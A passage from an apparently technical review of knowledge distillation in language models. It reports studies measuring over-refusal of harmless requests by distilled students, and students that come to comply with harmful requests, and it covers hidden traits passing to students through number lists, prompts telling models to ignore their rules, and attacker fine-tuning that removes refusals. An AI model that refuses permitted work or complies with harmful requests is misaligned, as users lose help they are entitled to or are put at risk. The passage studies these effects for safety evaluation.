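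However, when they excluded tokens with a probability below 5%, which should remove most of the linked numbers, owl transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell only from 60% to about 28%. They accept that other mechanisms may contribute. Blank and colleagues report that a later study by Schrodi and colleagues found the trait still passed to students trained only on tokens without such links. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to a few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), excluding those positions from training mostly removes the effect. A blog post, *Was it owl a dream*, also questions the linked-token explanation, but it is based on one night's work and its author calls the results inconclusive.

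Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns the teacher's direction as a whole. When they reset a student's activations along the direction it had learned, the student lost more than half of its new preference. For four animals, adding the direction to the original model did not produce the preference, and students did not learn it from number lists either.

Nief and colleagues question how general the effect is. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights, with a setting called the rank that determines the add-on's size. Qwen named wolves 8.9% of the time before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32 and 10.3% after training at rank 512. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared, as it did for Blank and colleagues in three models. Removing the system prompt used in training reduced the rank-32 result to 12.9%. But Hadley and Gultepe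 (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, strengthened the effect by adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student, which increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

An inherited trait can also look new because it changes as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher told to love emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald. The study tested 900 combinations of teacher and training condition, each with 30 possible traits. In 678 of them, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. This would have happened about 870 times if the gains had nothing to do with the teacher's trait, so the teacher's trait did have an influence. But someone who saw that the student liked green and checked the teacher only for green could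 wrongly conclude that the preference was new.

### How much of a teacher's behaviour reaches the student

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered two chat models to comply with harmful requests more often. They trained students of the same size and family on the altered models' answers to harmless questions, and control students on the unaltered models' answers. The transfer ratio is the difference in compliance between student and control, divided by the difference between the altered and unaltered teacher.

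| Model family | Unaltered teacher | Altered teacher | Control student | Student of altered teacher | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1% | 45% | 2% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2 | 1% | 94% | 2% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 | 1% | 97% | 2% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4% | 23% | 6% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4% | 92% | 6% | 60% | 0.61 |

Each rate comes from only 100 requests. Konig and colleagues also didn't test whether a random alteration of the teacher would have had a similar effect, so some of the transfer could reflect general damage to the teacher.

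If entanglements pass from teacher to student in the same way, an inherited one will usually be weaker in the student than in the teacher. If a student is clearly more entangled than its teacher, something else probably contributed, such as the student's small size or distillation's tendency to exaggerate what the teacher does.

A trait can also be present in the teacher's data without the student acquiring it, so a student's lack of a trait is poor evidence that its teacher lacked it. Hu and colleagues developed a method for reconstructing the teacher's system prompt from its number lists, and in 18 of 20 runs the reconstructed prompt included the right animal. The method also worked on some lists that had not changed the student's preferences.

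### What this means for smaller students

A student narrower than its teacher cannot start from the same weights, because its weight matrices have different shapes. The small Qwen and Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did not share its starting weights either. Subliminal learning from number lists should therefore matter little for most small students. They can still inherit an association from text or probabilities that express it. If a teacher writes "she" whenever it mentions a nurse, any student can learn the pattern.

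Mistral made its small models by pruning, or cutting down, a larger one, so they began with weights derived from a teacher's. Kitkana and Arora note that developers often start students this way because it improves results. The theorem and the number-list experiments don't show how much a pruned student would pick up, because the theorem assumes identical starting weights and the experiments mainly used students the same size as their teachers.

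Narrow networks may pass on unrelated behaviors more easily. Zhang and Chen trained small networks to classify both digits and clothes, then trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started as a copy of the teacher from before that change and learned to match only the teacher's digit scores. With four hidden units, the student confused the clothes 41% as often as the teacher did, with a standard error of 16 points. Wider networks passed on less of the confusion. Four units probably have to serve both tasks, so a change to one task affects the other. But the teacher was as narrow as the student, and a wide teacher's digit scores might not carry the same trace of the confusion.

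It is uncertain whether any of this applies to entanglement between concepts. Nature Asia notes that the traits in the original study were simple, such as favourite animals and trees. These preferences differ from a link between two concepts, such as gender and occupation. The theorem also covers only what the teacher learned after starting from the same model as the student. If that model already entangled two concepts, the student would have begun with the same entanglement.

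### Overlaps that unrelated models share

Two models can have the same entanglement even if neither learned from the other. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare two small language models, GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M. They found 459,229 pairs of features that had unrelated meanings (similarity below 0.2) but overlapping directions (cosine similarity above 0.4), and that had a counterpart in the other model. One type links locations with data types in programming languages.

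Two other language models then searched for less obvious connections, such as events that tend to occur together. At least one of them found a plausible connection for 27.7% of the pairs. In a separate test, a model compared an overlapping pair with a pair that had much less overlap but equally similar meanings. It picked the overlapping pair as more closely related 64.3% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Some of the overlaps therefore seem to reflect real associations, but most have no obvious explanation.

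Gong and colleagues' 2026 ICLR poster describes superposition as "NOT random". The number of feature pairs that overlap in both models is weak evidence for this by itself, because a dictionary of 32,768 features contains about 537 million pairs, and some would overlap in both by chance. A better measure would be how often pairs that overlap in one model also overlap in the other, compared with randomly chosen pairs. Larger models also showed signs of the same overlaps for only some kinds of concept, such as locations.

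If two models do tend to overlap the same concepts, a likely reason is that both learned largely from English text on the internet. A teacher, its student and an unrelated model could then all associate "nurse" with "female", even if distillation neither caused nor transmitted the association.

### A decision rule

To tell these cases apart, a tester can run the same test on the teacher, the student and an unrelated model of the student's size. The unrelated model should share neither a teacher nor starting weights with the student. The invented scores below are cross-effects of gender on occupation, and the tester has decided in advance to ignore scores under 0.10.

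| Teacher | Student | Unrelated small model | What the results point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.04 | A new entanglement, possibly caused by distillation |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.04 | An inherited entanglement |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | A common entanglement, probably from shared data or meaning |
| 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.38 | An entanglement common among small models, so the teacher is probably not the cause |

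A low score shows that the teacher kept the concepts apart only if the measurement is precise enough. If the teacher's score of 0.03 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.16, the true value could be above the threshold, and the tester needs more data before calling the entanglement new. An interval from 0 to 0.06 would rule out a true value above the threshold.

Before concluding that an entanglement is new, the tester should also check the teacher for related associations, because of cases like emerald and green. If the student began as an existing model, the tester should run the same test on the version of that model from before distillation. Even then, the unrelated model may differ from the student in data and design, so attributing the entanglement to distillation requires the full four-model comparison.

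The best way to check whether a student inherited an entanglement is to distill another student in the same way from a teacher without it. If the new student doesn't have the entanglement either, the original almost certainly inherited it. Ahn and colleagues came close to this when they distilled a student from a teacher treated for gender bias. The student's average SEAT score fell by only about a sixth, so either the treatment left much of the teacher's bias in place or most of the student's association came from elsewhere.

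## What distillation has done to aligned language models

Alignment training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, avoid stereotypes and answer honestly. To stay useful, the model must also keep some closely related concepts apart. It must distinguish a harmful topic from a harmful request, so that it can answer a parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. It must distinguish a social group's name from the stereotypes about that group. It must also distinguish politeness from agreement, so that it can correct a user politely.

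A student that merged harmful topics with harmful requests could only help with both or refuse both. Researchers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal, or false refusal. Most studies of distilled models measure how often a student complies with harmful requests, but few also measure over-refusal. None of the studies below tests whether distillation merges politeness with agreement.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

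Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a distinct direction for harmfulness. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers after the instruction, clustered by whether the model would refuse.

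The models wrongly refused some requests that they had internally represented as harmless at the end of the instruction. Over-refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model has merged topic and request.

To test the harmfulness and refusal directions causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Shifting a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No". One weakness is that the test counts "No" as a refusal, as the researchers confirmed when a reader of their online summary asked. The refusal direction may therefore have preserved the "No" by making that word more likely, regardless of any effect on the model's judgment of harm.

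The separation also varies by layer. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the two directions nearly coincide in the middle layers and are furthest apart in the late ones. A fair comparison of teacher and student would have to cover every layer, especially if the student has fewer layers.

Alignment training seems to create some of this separation. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Setting 0.0005–0.001% of the weights to zero (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. In models without alignment training, reducing harmful answers by the same amount damaged general ability much more.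 Even a wide student could therefore lack the separation because it missed that training.

The pruned models also refused more harmless questions about financial advice, which is close to subjects that models learn to refuse. So even models of 8 to 32 billion parameters may link harmful requests to harmless ones on similar subjects, and a student that links them may have inherited this from its teacher.

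### Small models and their larger siblings

If distillation merged a prompt's topic with its request, small distilled models should refuse harmless requests more often than their larger siblings. Developers have disclosed that Ministral 3, the small R1 models and the smaller Qwen3 chat models were distilled. Google pretrained the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models by distillation, but not the 27B model. Meta made the two small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and training the result partly on the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. For closed models, Anthropic has said only in general terms that companies routinely distill their own models, without identifying which products are distilled.

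The developers' reports contain few bias results for these students. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tallies what several model reports cover. By its count, the Qwen3 report includes no safety or bias tests, and the report on the DeepSeek-R1 students includes only safety tests. The reports on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 include both, but those are large models.

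Independent researchers have published some paired results on refusal. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to take on a persona, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and do a harmless task. The table shows how often models falsely refused when asked to rate how offensive a text is.

| Family | Smallest model tested | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
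| Llama 2 | 7B: 76.5% | 13B: 87.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 1.9% | 3B: 0.1% |
| Qwen1.5 | 7B: 0.4% | 32B: 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.2% | 32B: 0% |
| Gemma | 2B: 0.2% | 7B: 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 2.2% | 9B: 13.2%; 27B: 3.8% |

The smallest model refused clearly less often than the largest in three families and clearly more often in one. The distilled models follow no consistent pattern either. One of the two Gemma 2 students refused more often than the 27B model, and the other refused less often. Both Llama 3.2 students refused less often than Llama 3.1 8B, one of their teachers, which refused 6.1% of the time.

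Gemma 2 9B refused only 0.03% of the time without a persona, so naming a group in the persona caused nearly all its refusals. But Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted any answer that began with a phrase like "as an AI" as a refusal, so some of these may have been objections to role-play. The models also refused almost as often for white personas as for Black ones (12.3% and 14.7% on average), which doesn't suggest that they had tied one group to a particular stereotype.

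*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models for over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with compliance (r = −0.03). If all the models separated topic from request equally well and differed only in caution, the more cautious ones would over-refuse more and comply less, giving a negative correlation. Its absence suggests that models also differ in how well they separate the two. This inference is uncertain because several models had compliance rates near zero, which leaves little variation to correlate. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares how Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B decline 200 requests, but it cannot detect such differences because all the requests are unsafe.

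Training data can cause over-refusal in large models as well as small ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on responses to harmful requests that either included an explicit statement of refusal or gave only the reasons against complying. Including the statement raised false refusals in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Giving only the reasons produced the fewest false refusals and left safety about the same. A 72-billion-parameter model should have enough capacity to keep the two concepts apart, so a student that over-refuses may have learned to do so from explicit refusals in its training data, not because it lacks capacity.

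### Stereotypes in the DeepSeek-R1 students

Kini and colleagues also tested four students of DeepSeek-R1 against instruction-tuned models of the same size and family. Each model had to agree or disagree with stereotyped statements. With a neutral system prompt, the students gave stereotyped answers 10.50% of the time, compared with 4.91% for the instruction-tuned models. Under "untargeted" prompts, which told the model to ignore its rules but did not name a group, the rates were 8.75% and 1.82%. Average toxicity scores were similar, at 20.28 for the students and 17.72 for the instruction-tuned models.

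The individual results vary much more. Each cell below gives the instruction-tuned model's result first and the student's second. "Targeted" prompts included an instruction to dislike a particular group.

| Model pair | Stereotyped, neutral (%) | Stereotyped, untargeted (%) | Stereotyped, targeted (%) | Toxicity, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 16 → 39 | 6 → 25 | 5 → 23 | 11.9 → 23.3 |
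| Qwen 7B | 2 → 2 | 0 → 4 | 1 → 2 | 32.6 → 15.7 |
| Llama 8B | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 79 → 22 | 8.1 → 19.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 | 65 → 54 | 27.4 → 22.4 |
| Average | 4.5 → 10.5 | 1.8 → 8.8 | 37.5 → 25.3 | 20.0 → 20.3 |

The baselines in the last row differ from the published ones because the published ones also include models from other comparisons in the study. With a neutral prompt, the four students' rates rose by a total of 24 points, 23 of which came from the smallest student. All four got worse under untargeted prompts, but the average improved under targeted prompts. The toxicity average was stable, although the changes that make it up ranged from −17 to +12 points.

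Superposition would predict a large effect in the narrowest student, but we would also expect one if a very small model understood the statements less well. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the students never received the alignment training of the instruction-tuned models they were compared with. DeepSeek started them from Qwen and Llama base models, using versions specialized in mathematics for the two smallest. The same caveat applies to the students' score on a set of harmful requests, where Kini and colleagues report that safety fell from 80% to 20%.

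The students also appeared to refuse too often. Asked whether an everyday action was morally wrong, they were counted as refusing 32% of the time, while the instruction-tuned models almost always answered. But some of these refusals may have been answers in the wrong format. Another small reasoning model in the study was counted as refusing every such question, but none after it was shown five worked examples.

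### Less safe after imitating a safer teacher

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make three student models safer by fine-tuning them on OpenAI o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, to which the teacher gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time.

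| Student | Before distillation | After distillation | After distillation on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

All three rates rose, although the change for Llama could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o graded the answers and was somewhat stricter than human graders. In a sample of 300 answers, it judged 150 unsafe, compared with 136 for the human graders.

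The last column suggests that the cause was a set of "boundary" responses, which made up about a third of the teacher's responses. They discussed the sensitive subject at length while staying safe, instead of simply refusing or giving a harmful answer. Without them, two students became safer than they were before distillation, and the third's loss of safety shrank by more than half. Removing them also shortened the training, so a student trained on an equally small random sample would be a useful control.

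Zhang and colleagues suggest that distillation may also have amplified the teacher's weaknesses. If so, the students must have learned them from the content of its responses, since subliminal learning mostly fails when teacher and student have different base models.

### The same data in a different format

Even harmless training data can make a student less safe. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small chat models from larger models in the same families, using ordinary instructions. They varied only the prompt template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. They trained some students with the usual chat template and others on plain text, then used the chat template for all of them in the main tests.

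The study also fine-tuned the same small models on the same data without a teacher, which few safety studies do. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests on two benchmarks.

| Student and benchmark | Before | Fine-tuned without teacher, chat template | Distilled, chat template | Distilled, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
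| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

The chat template did more damage than plain text in every row. The largest increase, Gemma's on SORRY-Bench, was just as large without a teacher, so imitation did not cause it. With the chat template, adding a teacher changed the SORRY-Bench results by between −1.8 and +2.2 points. It changed the HarmBench results by +17.3 points for Llama, +6.3 for Gemma and −1.1 for Qwen. Imitation may therefore do some harm of its own, but less consistently than fine-tuning on harmless data.

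Budathoki and colleagues' results for Llama on HarmBench suggest that whether teacher and student use the same template matters more than the student's template itself, which they conclude is the main cause. Compliance was high when the templates matched, whether both were chat (39.8%) or plain text (29.8%). When the templates differed, it was 11.4% or 13.4%, close to the original 12.2%.

### Overwriting or merging

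The main weakness of these studies as evidence for entanglement is their baseline. Zhang and Budathoki compare each student with the same model before distillation, and Kini compares each student with another model of the same size. None of them tests whether the student merges topic and request where the teacher keeps them apart. Zhang reports the teacher's rate of unsafe answers, but a student can have a higher rate without having merged topic and request.

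Gemma 2 2B gave unsafe answers 5% of the time before distillation and 21.6% after. Its width didn't change, so it had room to keep harmful requests distinct from harmful topics. The simplest explanation is that the new training overwrote the safety training, so the student still recognizes harmful requests but refuses them less reliably. The alternative is that distillation merged the two concepts.

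The two explanations predict different things:

| Test | If training overwrote refusal | If topic and request merged |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless questions on harmful topics | Fall or stay the same | Rise and fall together with refusals of harmful requests |
| Internal reading of a request's harmfulness | About as accurate as before | Depends on the topic |
| Students of different widths | Wide ones can suffer too | Narrow ones suffer most |
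| Different data or format, same student | Can prevent most of the damage | Makes less difference |

An invented example shows why a test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The last column is the difference in the log-odds of refusal between the two.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless questions on the same topics | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 98% | 5% | 6.8 |
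| Student with overwritten refusal | 71% | 0.3% | 6.8 |
| Student that has merged the two | 71% | 35% | 1.5 |

Both students would get the same score on a benchmark of harmful requests, but for different reasons. Overwriting has made one student less inclined to refuse anything, while the merged student can hardly tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Training the merged student to be more cautious would not help much, because if it refused 98% of harmful requests, it would also refuse about 92% of the harmless questions.

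Even when a test includes both kinds of request, refusal rates cannot distinguish a model whose representation of harm has degraded from one that fails to use an intact representation, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out. The paper's attempt to separate these cases with a probe failed, and the authors withdrew that attempt.

Other evidence mostly supports overwriting. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal judgment of harm. In Zhang's study, changing the data while keeping the student's width the same prevented much or all of the damage, and students of 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe. However, the boundary responses are ambiguous. Training students to discuss harmful topics also made them comply with harmful requests, as would be expected if they had merged topic and request. Testing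 them on harmless questions about those topics would have helped distinguish the explanations.

Budathoki and colleagues provide the only internal measurements before and after distillation. In each model they computed the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, and measured how far apart the two sets of prompts lay along it. After distillation with the chat template, this gap shrank by 52% in Gemma, 30% in Qwen and 9% in Llama. The direction also rotated, and its cosine similarity to the original was between 0.53 and 0.75. After distillation on plain text, the similarity was at least 0.97.

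The gap may have shrunk because the students changed how they represent familiar material, rather than because they merged concepts, since the harmless prompts came from the same dataset as the distillation prompts. The harmless prompts were also ordinary instructions rather than harmless questions about dangerous subjects. A direction computed from these prompts therefore reflects both the topic and the request, and cannot show whether a student separates the two.

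The Llama student trained on plain text is a clearer case. Its compliance on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 29.8%, but its refusal direction hardly moved and the gap widened slightly. Its behaviour got worse without any visible loss of the internal distinction, as we would expect from overwriting.

Some unsafe behaviour may instead be left over from before distillation. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six students on the safety reasoning of stronger models. When a student answered unsafely, its activations were closer to those of the same model before distillation than when it answered safely. When students retried the prompts they had answered unsafely, they answered many of them safely more than half the time.

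Pathmanathan and Huang then generated eight answers to each prompt and kept the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, whereas choosing an answer at random had almost no effect. Distillation seems to have given these students a new way of responding without fully replacing the old one. A student that had merged concepts might also answer borderline requests inconsistently, but merging would not explain why the unsafe answers resemble the original model's.

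### What carries over to frontier models

Overwriting can happen even when the student has enough width, so it could also affect frontier students. But the distilled models in these studies have at most 14 billion parameters, and the damage may be smaller in larger models. In Zhang's study, distillation raised the unsafe rate by 2.6 points in Qwen3 8B and by 0.85 in Qwen3 14B. A company distilling its own model can also add more alignment training afterwards, which most of these experiments did not include.

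Merging is harder to predict. Frontier students are probably wide by the standards of these experiments, but they also need more features, because they have to work in many languages and handle code, images and long tasks. Merging depends on how much narrower a student is than the teacher whose features it is meant to keep. The largest Llama 3.1 model used to train Llama 3.2 3B is 8,192 dimensions wide, and the student is 3,072. By the rule of thumb from the toy models of superposition, the teacher could keep about 34 million features well separated and the student about 4.7 million, a seventh as many. That ratio would be the same if both models were ten times as wide.

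Merging should affect common and important features least. Harmfulness is probably one of these in an aligned model, because safety training uses it constantly. If merging occurs at frontier scale, it is more likely to affect distinctions the model rarely has to make, such as that between a small ethnic group's name and a stereotype about it or, in a language with little training data, between a harmful topic and a harmful request.

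Zhang's results for less common languages are weaker support for this than they first appear. Qwen3 8B's unsafe rate rose by 6.1 points in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 1.7 points in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. But before distillation, 87% of its Swahili answers were unintelligible or irrelevant. That share fell by about 10 points after distillation, and unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. At least in Swahili, the student became less safe largely because more of its answers were intelligible and relevant, not because it had merged two concepts. Llama 3 8B showed almost no change across the three less common languages.

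A test of frontier students should therefore include rare languages and small groups, and count unintelligible answers separately. Outside researchers can run the behavioural part on any public model. For closed models, only the developer and evaluators it gives access to can compare the teacher's activations with the student's.

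## Choosing, testing and repairing a distilled model before release

A developer who wants a distilled model to keep its teacher's distinctions can adjust the student's size, training data, loss and starting weights, and can retrain or repair the student afterwards. Most studies of these remedies measured only outputs or bias scores, so they rarely show whether a remedy separated two concepts or left them entangled and only hid the effects.

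### How far to shrink the student

No study has identified a width below which concepts merge, but Sarkar and Deka offer a rough guide based on their Pythia students. They attribute any loss beyond the full-width student's to narrowness. This share of the total loss is 10% at three-quarters of the teacher's width, 20% at half, 42% at a quarter and 56% at an eighth.

But the power law fits the same data slightly better, and it levels off at 0.13 nats, well below the full-width student's 0.586. It predicts a loss of about 0.45 for a student twice as wide as the teacher, so width may still matter where the guide suggests it doesn't. The loss is also an average over all text, so merging two concepts that are rarely contrasted would barely change it.

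The choice of teacher also matters, but its effect varies by task. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared students of two Qwen2.5 teachers, with 14 and 72 billion parameters. The larger teacher produced worse students on some tasks and students that were as good or better on others. On some tasks, at least one student performed worse after distillation than before it.

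A wider student needs more compute for every query, and the extra width won't help if the student merged the concepts for another reason, such as a shortcut in its training data.

### Swapping gender in the training data

Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, changed both the student's training text and the teacher probabilities it learns from. For a sentence such as "She is a mother of two kids and works as a software engineer", they added a copy about a man who is a father of two and has the same job. For each possible next token, they took the higher of the teacher's probabilities after the original text and after the swapped text, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. If the teacher gives "nurse" a high probability after "she" and "engineer" a high probability after "he", the student learns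 to give both jobs a high probability after either pronoun.

The teacher was GPT-2, and the student had half as many layers. Gupta and colleagues had each model continue sentences about 18 groups of professions, then counted the continuations with mainly male words and those with mainly female words. The equitability ratio is the smaller count divided by the larger, so 1 means perfect balance. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

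| Model | Average equitability | Least balanced profession group | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.561 | 0.311 | 25.2 |
| Ordinary student | 0.492 | 0.237 | 40.9 |
| Student, adjusted probabilities only | 0.565 | 0.313 | 41.1 |
| Student, swapped sentences only | 0.748 | 0.497 | 40.9 |
| Student, both changes | 0.901 | 0.713 | 41.7 |

The two changes together made the student far more balanced than its teacher but raised perplexity by 2%. Swapping words from a list takes little effort, although 22 of the 500 swapped texts that the team checked by hand were wrong.

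The improvement did not extend to the student's activations. On a test similar to SEAT, the association between gender and career or family rose from 0.314 in the ordinary student to 0.532 in the student with both changes. The association between gender and science or arts went from −0.065 to 0.260. The team also trained a classifier on the students' activations to predict people's occupations from their biographies, and the gap in accuracy between men and women stayed at about 0.10. Tests of this kind are erratic, but the results suggest that the method improved the student's output without separating the concepts in its activations.

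Swapped sentences could in principle do more. If every occupation appears equally often with men and women, gender and occupation are uncorrelated, and a student with limited capacity gains nothing by merging them, according to the earlier two-feature calculation. But more counterexamples may do little if the student is too narrow to represent the distinction, which is why *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* recommends matching the training data to a small student's capacity.

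### Blending gendered words in the loss

Ahn and colleagues, who had blamed output matching for much of DistilBERT's gender bias, changed that part of the training. Whenever a word from a list of ten pairs appeared, such as "he" and "she", they blended the student's input x and the teacher's logits y for the two words:

x̄ = λ x_male + (1 − λ) x_female

ȳ = λ y_male + (1 − λ) y_female

The weight λ was drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the student learned from a mixture of "he" and "she" instead of either word alone. The average SEAT score fell from 0.992 to 0.738, compared with 0.836 for a student whose teacher had already been treated for gender bias.

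The average conceals a large difference between the tests that use gendered words and those that use names.

| Student | Average of three tests with gendered words | Average of three tests with names | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 0.65 | 1.34 | 0.992 |
| Treated teacher | 0.55 | 1.12 | 0.836 |
| Blended words | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.738 |

Blending reduced the score by 58% on gendered words but by only 10% on names, where the treated teacher did better. Nine of the ten pairs on the list were gendered words, and the other was Mary and John. If blending had separated gender from career in general, the score on names should have fallen much more. Blending may instead have made "he" and "she" harder for the student to tell apart, which would lower the score by removing information about gender.

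The average GLUE score stayed at 76.7, so the method seems to do little harm to general ability, although scores fell slightly on five of the eight tasks and a gain of 2.2 points on one small task offset most of those losses. GLUE also doesn't test whether a student can still use "he" and "she" correctly, the ability that blending is most likely to damage.

### Better data, smaller steps and the teacher's weights

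Cheng and colleagues tested three remedies for students that rely on spurious correlations. The first was to improve the data, using filtered, generated examples for the language tasks and groups of equal size for the image tasks. The second was repeated distillation, in which each student serves as the teacher for the next smaller one. The third was to start the student from the teacher's weights, copying only the first few layers if the student was smaller.

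The table shows the teacher's lead over the student, in percentage points. The last column corrects the published figure for the spurious gap by subtracting the lead on ordinary examples from the lead on hard ones.

| Remedy | Ordinary examples | Hard examples | Extra spurious gap, as published | Extra spurious gap, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
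| Repeated distillation | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

Better data, repeated distillation and starting from the teacher's weights all brought the student closer to its teacher on the hard examples, and better data helped most. But the recalculated gap narrowed only when the student started from the teacher's weights. The other two methods helped more on ordinary examples than on hard ones, so they may have improved the students generally without making them rely less on shortcuts. The teachers also got the better data, so part of the change in the better-data row could come from them.

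Repeated distillation requires a training run for every intermediate model, and each run is another chance to lose a distinction. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, model this for a student that must distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. They call its ability to do so K. In their model, a new student starts with less of this ability than its teacher, by a fraction a that grows with the reduction in size, and regains some by imitation. If the students have no prior leaning towards refusing or answering, the change in K per generation is

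dK/dl = −aK + 4γ tanh(K/4)

where γ is the strength of imitation and l counts the generations. The second term is never more than γK, so if a is larger than γ, K shrinks towards zero. The model therefore favours small reductions in size at each step. It assumes weak imitation, however, and Du and colleagues did not test this prediction on real students.

Copying the teacher's weights takes almost no compute, but it requires pruning if the student is narrower, and the student may inherit the teacher's entanglements more easily.

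### A safety teacher and a task teacher

If distillation has overwritten a model's refusals, a developer can retrain it with two teachers. Guo, Ma and colleagues developed this method in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that an attacker had fine-tuned to be useful at a task and also to answer harmful requests. The student starts as a copy of the compromised model. It learns to match the probabilities of the original aligned model (the safety teacher) on harmful prompts and those of the compromised model (the task teacher) on all other prompts.

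In one experiment, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to write database queries answered 62.1% of harmful prompts. Retraining on about 1,500 examples took 15 minutes and lowered that rate to 2.4%, while accuracy on the queries rose from 61.1% to 62.6%. In a related experiment, removing the task teacher hardly changed the rate of harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

The repair was weaker when a plain template replaced the chat template, with the repaired model answering 19.7% of harmful prompts. Guo and colleagues describe this as a limit of all such repairs, but the model's teacher, the original aligned model, answered 18.6% in the same format, so the student had recovered nearly all of its teacher's safety.

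This method suits students such as Gemma 2 2B, where distillation seems to have overwritten the safety training, because the earlier version of the student can serve as the safety teacher. It is less likely to teach a student to tell harmful requests from harmless questions about the same subject. The safety teacher guided the student only on harmful prompts, so the student could have learned to refuse anything on a dangerous subject, and Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Having the safety teacher also guide the student on harmless questions about those subjects would teach the distinction directly.

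### Repairing a finished student

Developers who no longer have the distillation data can try the method that Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*. It makes one small, targeted change to the student's weights:

1. Run the student on 10,000 samples of substitute text and estimate how strongly its outputs respond to changes in the weights. The result is a matrix G.
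2. Collect pairs of good and bad answers, and calculate the gradient g of a loss that rewards the good answer and penalizes a preference for the bad one.
3. Rescale the gradient so that it mostly avoids weights that affect ordinary text.
4. Subtract a small multiple β of the result from the weights θ:

θ_new = θ − β (G + λI)⁻¹ g

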